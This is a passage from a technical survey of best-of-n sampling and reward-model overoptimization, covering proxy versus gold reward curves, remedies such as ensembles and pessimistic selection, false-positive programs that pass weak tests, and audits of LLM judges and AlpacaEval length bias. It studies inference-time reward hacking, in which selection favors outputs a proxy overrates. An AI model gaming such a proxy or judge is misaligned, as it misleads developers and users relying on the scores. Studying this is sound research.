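A developer can also use the proxy for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights in many small steps to raise the proxy's scores for its responses. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows a different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). The score still rises and then falls as d increases, but they note that the formula is probably wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

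At equal KL, best-of-n at first gives higher true quality than reinforcement learning, but its quality peaks and starts to decline at a much smaller KL. This doesn't show that best-of-n is more efficient, because KL grows very differently in the two methods. The KL of best-of-n grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning starts each step from the already altered policy, and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

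Some of that movement has nothing to do with quality. A change in the policy's habits that affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score still adds to KL, while a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. The scales are also very far apart. Some of the reinforcement learning runs of Coste and colleagues passed an estimated KL of 150, which best-of-n could match only with more than 10⁶⁵ samples. (They estimated KL differently for the two methods, so the comparison is rough.)

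Gao and colleagues therefore also compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy score, where the two curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score.

### The same pattern with an answer key

Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they measured quality with an answer key instead of the gold model. They had several small language models generate about 20,000 responses to each of roughly 1,000 test problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. When the selector was OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant chat project, accuracy rose at small n and then fell, while the average reward of the selected answers kept rising.

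At n = 8,192, selection with OASST gave lower accuracy than a single random sample for all four policies with tabulated results. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 12% lower in relative terms, and Phi-3-Mini's was about 6% lower. With ARMO-RM, the strongest of the four reward models, the same procedure raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 64%. In a plot of ARMO-RM's scores for one typical problem, the best correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, so drawing more samples could only help. Overoptimization therefore depends on which selector is used for which task, and some pairings show no decline even at thousands of samples.

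*From Curiosity to Caution* reports a decline at much smaller n. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the selector, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by n = 512. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small Skywork reward models from 2025. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

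### Where the turn comes

With a poor enough selector, performance can start to decline at values of n that developers commonly use. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which performance fell above n = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. When Jinnai and colleagues tested a reward model trained on little data, performance fell above n = 32.

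Even a selector that scores nearly all responses correctly can lead best-of-n to pick worse ones. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built an artificial selector that matched true quality except among its top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. From about n = 50, a selection rule tuned to allow for this fault achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. A gap at that n is plausible, because the highest-scoring of 16 responses falls in the top 5% just over half the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time.

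Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, but it is too general as stated. Suppose a response is good if its selector score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 4, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds if quality itself rises and then falls only once as the selector's score increases. That is a reasonable description of the averaged curves in these experiments, but a developer can't assume it for every prompt.

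### Remedies: a better n or a softer choice

The simplest remedy is to stop before the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the peak. It takes a set of responses that have both selector scores and true scores, converts the selector scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which further samples stop helping. The true scores could come from a stronger reward model that needs too much computation to run on every prompt. This calibration happens once and adds no computation to each answer.

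The same procedure can tune soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the selector's score. At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,600 responses per prompt. With a well-chosen λ, quality stayed at its peak even when n was far too large, though the extra responses didn't raise it further. In runs where the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

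### Remedies: several reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data, each with a different random seed. If one proxy scores a response too highly, the others may not. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for differences among the scores.

With correct labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules gave final gold scores about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. With 25% of labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. The gold score did not decline up to n = 12,500 under the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. Plain averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one model's very high score can pull up the average.

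These percentages compare results at n = 12,500, where a single proxy may already be far past its peak, so the advantage over a single proxy with a well-chosen n would be smaller. Using five models also requires five rounds of fine-tuning and scoring every response five times. Coste and colleagues found little benefit beyond four or five models.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. The five proxies were trained from the same pretrained model on the same labels, so if those labels favored long answers, all five would probably learn to favor them. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

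### Remedies: preferring typical responses

If the errors are worst on unusual responses, a selector can give some credit for being ordinary. Jinnai and colleagues add a bonus to each response's reward for its average similarity to the other samples:

$$\text{score}(y) = r(x,y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(y, y_i).$$

This β is a weight the developer chooses, and it is unrelated to the β in the overoptimization curve. When it is zero, the rule is ordinary best-of-n, and when it is very large, the rule picks the most central response regardless of reward. A sentence-embedding model converts each response to a vector, and the similarity of two responses is measured by comparing the directions of their vectors.

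They tested the rule with up to 128 samples, three proxies and a stronger reward model, Eurus, as the gold model. The proxies were fairly poor, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with Eurus. The rule beat plain best-of-n in a wide range of settings, but the best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the proxy and the dataset, so β needs tuning for each new combination. For one proxy, the best β on every dataset was 20, the largest they tried, so an even stronger preference for typical responses might have done better.

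Jinnai and colleagues also tried penalizing responses with a KL term, as developers do in reinforcement learning, and found that this usually didn't help. One reason is that KL treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different responses, while an embedding model places them close together.

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the similarity bonus because the computation it requires grows with the square of n. This is true of similarity measures that need a separate calculation for every pair of responses. But with the embeddings that Jinnai and colleagues use, a response's average similarity equals a single product of its vector with the average vector, so the computation can grow in proportion to n.

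The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* uses the reward model's internal activations to measure how familiar a response is. A small network learns to predict these activations on ordinary responses from the policy. It predicts poorly on responses unlike those it trained on, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The table gives accuracy in percent. The network trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two datasets test whether the penalty generalizes.

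| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the combination beats the reward model's peak by 3.3 points, so it does more than prevent the decline. But on the two harder datasets, the best results come from ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar response. This suggests that OASST is a poor selector for those tasks, and a developer who saw these results should replace it.

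Part of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after a row of hash marks. In one example, the reward model ranked a response first out of 1,000 even though it was long, wrong and lacked that marker, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Familiar responses tend to follow the requested format, which helps on this benchmark but isn't the same as better reasoning.

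The penalty roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring. The small network must be trained first, but this requires only prompts and the policy's own responses. A network that predicted the activations more accurately did not improve selection, apparently because it also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

### Remedies: limiting how far selection can go

Under best-of-n, drawing more samples also raises the limit on how much likelier any one response can become. Huang and colleagues separate this limit from the number of samples. Their method, a form of rejection sampling, gives each response the weight

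$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where β is again a setting chosen by the developer, and λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average one over the samples. The method goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose the reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, so the method returns only responses from the top fifth, and the best response becomes ten times as likely as it was before selection. Drawing more samples doesn't change either number. This is called pessimism because it avoids relying fully on the highest scores, and the theory in the previous section explains why that can help.

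The results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K show when the pessimistic method helps. The figures are relative changes in accuracy compared with a single sample, with n = 8,192 for best-of-n and the best β for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +25% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% |

The pessimistic method turns a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, but it gives up about a sixth of the improvement with the strongest, because most of the high scores it discounts are accurate. It needs no additional model, and it can stop scanning the samples as soon as it accepts one. But it needs the policy's samples to set the cutoff, and the developer has to tune β.

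### Comparison with a well-chosen n

Most of these comparisons are between the new method and best-of-n with a very large n, which is easy to beat when the selector is poor. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with a properly tuned n performs about as well as their own method. They think this is because their tasks have right-or-wrong answers, for which tuned best-of-n is near-optimal in theory. They also ran a small trial on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has open-ended answers, but with 128 questions and five repetitions the results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

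Khalaf and colleagues' soft selection likewise matched the best n in their trained-proxy tests. The clearest exception is the familiarity penalty, which had a 3.3-point advantage on GSM8K. However, that result comes from one policy and one weak reward model, and the penalty was built using that dataset's training problems.

Tuning n, λ or β requires some true scores, but tuning mistakes do less harm with the more elaborate methods. Huang and colleagues found that their method declined less than best-of-n across a range of β, although avoiding the decline entirely usually took some tuning. For a developer who can check a few hundred answers, trying several values of n is the sensible first step, and a better reward model is likely to improve results more than any of these rules. On Mistral-7B, replacing OASST with ARMO-RM changed the result at n = 8,192 much more than the pessimistic method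 did.

### The gold model is also a reward model

The gold model in these simulations is itself an imperfect reward model. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy chose "A sponge", which is the right answer, and the gold model scored it 0.48. At n = 30,000 the proxy chose a response about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, so the simulation counts it as the better answer. A curve of gold scores therefore measures how far a proxy departs from a larger model, but not how far the larger model departs from human judgment. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

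They also warn that reward models may have correlated errors. Their proxies and gold model all came from the GPT-3 family, so the models probably shared some errors. The simulation treats those shared errors as true quality, and in that respect it makes selection look safer than it is. Other differences could make selection look either safer or riskier. The gold model always gave the same verdict on the same pair, while people are inconsistent. Coste and colleagues imitated this inconsistency by flipping labels at random, but human mistakes follow patterns, such as a liking for confident or lengthy answers, and a proxy can learn a pattern much more easily than random noise.

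The shape of the curve is therefore better supported than the position of its peak. The same rise and fall appears in the GSM8K experiments, where answers are checked against an answer key. But the n at which true quality starts to fall in a simulation with a 44-million-parameter proxy is weak evidence of where it would start to fall with a modern reward model, which is many times larger and trained on people's choices.

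## Tests with checkable answers and audits of the selector

Researchers can use an answer key or a set of software tests to measure how well selection works without relying on another reward model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, using standard benchmarks and the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1.0. Two off-the-shelf reward models, ArmoRM (called ARMO-RM in the previous section) and FsfairX, then each selected one response.

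Three of the four benchmarks have checkable answers: GSM8K, HumanEval (164 short programming tasks with tests) and MMLU-Redux (3,000 multiple-choice questions on 30 subjects). In the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, a language model grades open-ended answers. The single-sample scores, including GPT-4-Turbo's, are averages over many samples. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the lower-scoring reward model. The recovery figures are calculated from the other columns.

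| Benchmark | n | Single-sample score | Selected scores | Oracle score | Recovery | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 64.4 | 84.2, 85.7 | 98.3 | 58%, 63% | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 128 | 31.8 | 60.4, 62.2 | 92.1 | 47%, 50% | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 32 | 50.7 | 63.1, 63.9 | 90.3 | 31%, 33% | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16 | 29.2 | 30.0, 31.2 | 41.2 | 7%, 17% | 50.1 |

Song and colleagues conclude that best-of-n lets small models match or surpass GPT-4-Turbo. Llama does this on all three benchmarks with checkable answers when an oracle selects the answer, but only on GSM8K when a real reward model selects it. Eight samples were enough there. They also found that drawing still more samples stopped improving results with the reward models.

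The HumanEval gain of about 30 points is mostly an effect of temperature. At temperature 1.0, Llama's programs passed 31.8% of the time on average, but a single response at temperature zero scored 58.5%. Using a reward model to choose among 128 samples beat that score by only two to four points. On GSM8K, the temperature-zero score was 67.6%, so selection still added about 17 points.

These results come from 2024 models. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K on the first attempt, so selection can add little, and the size of these gains is mainly of historical interest. The gap between the selected and oracle scores is more informative, but part of it comes from how the oracle score is calculated.

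### Lucky guesses

A policy that guessed at random on a four-option multiple-choice test would score about 25% with one sample per question. With 32 samples, its oracle score, which counts a question as correct if any sample is correct, would be about 99.99% (1 − 0.75³²), even though every answer was a guess.

Llama's oracle score of 90.3 on MMLU-Redux is lower than that because the model doesn't guess at random, and on some questions it gives wrong options nearly every time. But an unknown part of the 90.3 comes from questions where one of the 32 samples chose the right letter by luck. A selector can't reliably pick out a lucky guess unless it can identify the correct answer without help. The low recovery on MMLU-Redux is therefore weaker evidence of a poor selector than the same figure would be on GSM8K, where a random number is rarely right.

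### Wrong programs that pass the tests

HumanEval's oracle score has a different flaw, which is that it counts any program that passes the benchmark's tests as correct, and some wrong programs pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when a developer uses such tests as the selector, so that the policy keeps writing programs until one passes and the developer submits that one.

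Suppose that on one task a sampled program is correct with probability p, and wrong but good enough to pass with probability f. If the tests never reject a correct program, the chance of submitting a correct one within K attempts is

$$\big(1-(1-p-f)^K\big)\cdot\frac{p}{p+f}.$$

The first factor is the chance that any program passes, which approaches one as K grows. The second is the share of passing programs that are correct, which doesn't depend on K. With p = 10% and f = 5%, accuracy rises from 10% at one attempt to 54% at ten and then levels off at 67%. This model therefore can't match a stronger one that gets 70% right at the first attempt, however many programs it samples.

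To measure this cap, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests as the selector and HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests, as the evaluator. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, and repeated the experiment with 50 per task on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. The weaker a model was with one sample, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Many weaker models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. In one typical false positive, a program meant to keep only the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

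The cap matters only when the strong model's first-attempt accuracy exceeds the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct. A weak model can still overtake one that is only slightly better. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker for formal mathematics, sets no cap.

Accuracy in this setup levels off but doesn't fall as K grows, unlike accuracy under a poor reward model. The decline that Stroebl and colleagues report appears once wrong programs carry a penalty. If a correct program gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, submitting a passing program is worthwhile only if more than c/(1 + c) of such programs are correct, which is 80% at c = 4. Tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and false positives are more common on hard tasks, so passing programs from later attempts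 are less likely to meet that threshold. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At lower penalties the best number was much higher for some models, and they could not explain why.

They also point out that they would have missed the gap if they had used HumanEval's original tests both to select and to grade. Every false positive would then have counted as a success. Developers have the same problem when they report a score from tests that the system could run before submitting, even though no reward model is involved.

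### Reward models against majority vote

Majority vote needs no scoring, so where it is possible, a reward model is worth using only if it performs better. Song and colleagues did not include majority vote in their comparison.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that on math problems, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier choosing among 100 solutions slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model with one guess. Accuracy fell when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions. They got better results by taking a majority vote among the verifier's top three to five solutions out of 100. A large policy with a small verifier also did much better than a small policy with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on rough cues.

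*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two selectors fine-tuned from GPT-4 with a majority-vote baseline. The outcome model was trained on whether final answers were right. The process model was trained on 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and it scored each solution by the estimated probability that every step was correct. On 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, the process model selected a right answer 78.2% of the time, and its lead over majority vote grew with n. The outcome model was only slightly better than majority vote.

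They also tested the selectors on recent exams, with 100 solutions per problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

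The outcome model scored lower than majority vote on all three AP exams. Its small overall lead over majority vote comes entirely from the AMC, a mathematics competition on which the most common sampled answer was usually wrong.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

When the policy is a reasoning model, a reward model can still beat majority vote, but many don't. *TrajSelector* (2025) used Qwen3-8B as the policy and drew 32 samples for each problem in six mathematics contests. Its selector, a small model that uses the policy's internal representations, beat majority vote by an average of 4.61 percentage points and beat selection with other process reward models by 4.31 to 12.21 points. By subtraction, the best of those other models was 0.3 points above majority vote and the worst was 7.6 points below it.

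These averages are noisy. Four of the six contests have only 30 problems, and one more correct answer on any of those four raises the average by 0.56 points. Majority vote's average fell from 47.7 to 46.1 when the number of samples rose from five to ten. A lead of 0.3 points is therefore no evidence of an advantage. The 4.61-point lead is more convincing because it amounts to about eight problems on the 30-problem contests, but the winning method's developers reported it.

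A learned selector can match majority vote overall while doing worse on questions where most samples are correct and better on the rest. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two methods on questions where at least one of 32 samples was right and at least one was wrong. On 472 such questions from GSM8K, the selector was right 76.5% of the time and the vote 75.4%. On the 331 questions where most samples were correct, the selector was right 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. On the other 141, the vote was right 19.3% of the time, and the selector's overall figure implies about 38% for the selector.

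The selector did much better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. There it cut the error rate from 24.7% under majority vote to 3.1%. A Countdown solution is easy to check by doing the arithmetic, even when it is hard to find, whereas checking a solution to a word problem usually means understanding the problem well enough to solve it.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about images. Every external scorer it tested beat majority vote on hard questions where the policy kept giving the same wrong answer, which made up 85% of the samples on average. Voting can't correct an error that most of the samples share, so a selector with different knowledge can help most on these questions.

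#### Selecting or solving

A selector with different knowledge may answer the question itself and then look for the matching candidate. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this for questions about videos, using controls that separate a verifier's ability to answer the question from the benefit of seeing the candidates. Among five verifiers choosing from the same candidates, the weakest gained the most from seeing them. Weak verifiers also tended to choose by an answer's position in the list rather than by what the video showed.

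One verifier, built on a different model from the policy, beat majority vote by 7.94 points on the TempCompass benchmark. Across benchmarks, whether a verifier beat majority vote depended mainly on how close the vote already was to its ceiling, and second on the verifier's strength.

If a strong model solves each problem and then picks a weak model's sample that matches its own answer, the selected score mostly measures the strong model. A fair baseline would then include the strong model's own single-sample score, since a user who can run it as a selector could also ask it directly.

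The policy can also judge its own samples, so that no other model helps with the selection. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 128 candidates per problem. Its method, SCORPIO, compares candidates in groups of four. On contest mathematics and reasoning games, it raised peak accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the best alternative. On a coding benchmark, all methods performed about equally. Across six settings, accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the oracle score.

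Scoring each candidate more times would not have closed that gap, because averaging removes only a judge's random errors. The paper estimates that 91% to 99% of the ranking error left at high compute is bias, meaning the model makes the same mistake every time. It also found this bias in Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks in a computer terminal.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that combine votes and rewards, either by weighting each vote by its reward or by using reward and frequency together. The evidence for combining them is mixed even in the early work. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by doing so, but Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable improvement from weighting votes by their process model's scores.

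### An audit of a language model as selector

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 selects among responses to open-ended requests, where majority vote is of little use. The data consisted of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four candidate responses to each. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response was selected, with ties broken at random. Reference labels between 0 and 1, supplied with the data, measured the quality of the responses.

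GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Yet across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which a developer might accept as good enough.

#### Correlation within and between prompts

In best-of-n, a judge only has to rank responses to the same prompt, but the overall correlation also reflects how well it can tell which prompts tend to get good responses. An invented example with two prompts shows how much these two abilities can differ.

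| Prompt | Response | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | 20 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 30 |

The judge correctly scores responses to the easy prompt above responses to the hard one, so the correlation over all four rows is 0.95. But within each prompt, it gives the worse response the higher score. The responses it selects average 0.50 in quality, compared with 0.55 for random choice and 0.60 for the best possible choice, so recovery is −100%.

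To separate the two abilities, Landesberg subtracts each prompt's average from its scores and labels. In the example, this leaves true qualities of +0.05 and −0.05 for each prompt and judge's scores of −5 and +5, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. In the real data, that correlation was 0.27.

The overall correlation r is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages, r_b, and the within-prompt correlation, r_w:

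$$r = \sqrt{b_S\, b_O}\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\; r_w .$$

b_S and b_O are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores and in the labels that come from differences between prompts. Landesberg measured them at 74% and 81%, so the second term is about 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. A judge that chose at random within every prompt, but was otherwise the same, would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

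A developer can therefore improve the overall figure without changing a single choice, for instance by adding an estimate of the prompt's difficulty to each score. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that the same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. Landesberg also recalibrated the scores of five judges with a function that keeps their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery barely changed.

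Including obviously bad candidates has a similar effect. The dataset had a fifth response to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four.

#### Other judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

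| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The 21% figure therefore applies only to one judge and one way of asking for scores, and results vary widely across language models. In all five rows, recovery is within six points of the within-prompt correlation, although the Gaussian model in which the two are equal describes such data only roughly. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how much selection will help by measuring the within-prompt correlation on a few hundred labeled prompts.

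#### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. At least two candidates shared the top score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts, which made much of the final choice random.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly removes most ties. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, where the task is best-of-2.

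| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement with labels when neither is tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

When scoring responses separately, GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. When it compared the responses in these pairs directly, it almost always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices were right. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many of these responses, but its separate scores didn't reflect the difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a language model, where separate scores bunched into about a quarter of the available range and pairwise comparisons worked better.

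The 61.2% includes 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response, and it doesn't carry over to larger n. In a small test with four candidates, Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs for each prompt. For GPT-4.1-mini, recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts. For GPT-5, it fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. In a separate analysis of best-of-4, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with comparisons, but almost none of the prompts had all six. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is also far above the 21.0% in the main test, so these small tests don't show which method is better for four candidates.

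Ties don't fully explain the judge's wrong choices. When Landesberg had the judge score each response five times and averaged the results, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the judge's choices in that sample rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

#### Limits of the audit

The candidates in the main test came from several policies, while best-of-n usually draws them all from one. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. Landesberg also tested four samples from a single policy, and recovery was 2.2%. But that test covered only 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the selector and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores, so the true figure could be much higher.

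Landesberg also takes the reference labels as given. If they are noisy, the response with the highest label isn't always the best one, and even a perfect judge would fall short of full recovery. In the Gaussian model, a perfect judge would score only 70% if true quality had a within-prompt correlation of 0.7 with the labels. GPT-5.2's lead could mean that it judges better or that its preferences resemble those of whatever produced the labels.

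A test on 512 mathematics problems, with 32 candidates each, used objective labels. Recovery was 30%, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. Doubtful labels are therefore not the only cause of the low recovery in the main test, though how much they contribute is unknown.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the gain?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of response pairs. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accuracy predicts how well the model selects responses. Their benchmark has 3,197 prompts from real users and responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 scored the responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. In the pairwise part, the reward model must prefer the better of two responses. In the best-of-n part, it is given one good response and at least two worse ones, and must rank the good one first.

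The best-of-n part is harder than the pairwise part because the model must rank the winner above every loser. GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs. If its errors were independent, it would rank a winner above two losers 66% of the time (0.815²), which is close to its measured score of 63.9%. The lower scores in this part are therefore not enough by themselves to show a weakness that the pairwise test missed.

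The more useful test had each reward model choose among five responses on outside benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking of reward models with RMB's. RMB's best-of-n part generally predicted that ranking better than its pairwise part did. RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark of pairs, predicted it poorly. Zhou and colleagues ran this test only on reward models that output a single number, and their leaderboard lists only eight such models. With eight models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the comparison between benchmarks is suggestive at best.

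*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that, of the scorers trained for its image experiments, the one that ranked candidates best did worst on two recent reward benchmarks. Another scorer had learned to score human-written captions above the policy's own. When it chose among 16 captions from the policy, its picks contained more invented objects than random picks, because none of the candidates was human-written and the difference it had learned did not help to rank them.

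*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found a milder version with text. Its scorers learned to tell demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from responses by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one of each, they would rank the demonstration higher 83% of the time for answers written for adults and 91% for answers written for children. But when they selected among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, their choices were only modestly better than random ones. The 16 responses were often very similar, which probably left little to gain from selection.

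According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, tests which measurements of a reward model predict the results of training a policy with it, and labels responses in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following as right or wrong. The 512 mathematics problems in Landesberg's audit come from this release. In a best-of-4 version of that test, separate scores gave a recovery of 31.8%, compared with 86.7% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. A selector's recovery on one set of candidates is therefore a poor guide to its recovery on another, so a developer who plans to use best-of-n needs to test the selector on samples from the policy it will be used with.

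## Benchmarks graded by another model

Open-ended requests have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model grade the answers. Snorkel AI's 34.86 comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of this kind whose leaderboard also lists other best-of-n systems. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the last official update to December 27, 2024, so every model on the leaderboard is now old. The entries are still useful because several models appear both with and without selection.

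### How AlpacaEval 2 works

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 805 prompts that resemble what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The system being tested answers each prompt once. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo sees that answer and one written by GPT-4 Turbo, in random order, and outputs the probability that the system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, in percent. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 by definition, because its own answers are the baseline.

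At this sample size, a score near 30 has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so a difference of one or two points between systems is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

### Controlling for length

The judge tends to favor long answers. Dubois and colleagues at first left this uncorrected because the people in their data had a similar preference, but competition on the leaderboard showed how easily developers could exploit it. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0 to 64.3 percent when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise.

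They therefore added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the score would be if the system's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. For each system they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{system preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the system's general strength against GPT-4 Turbo, ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the length difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of prompt x. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer already much longer than the other gains little from extra length. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

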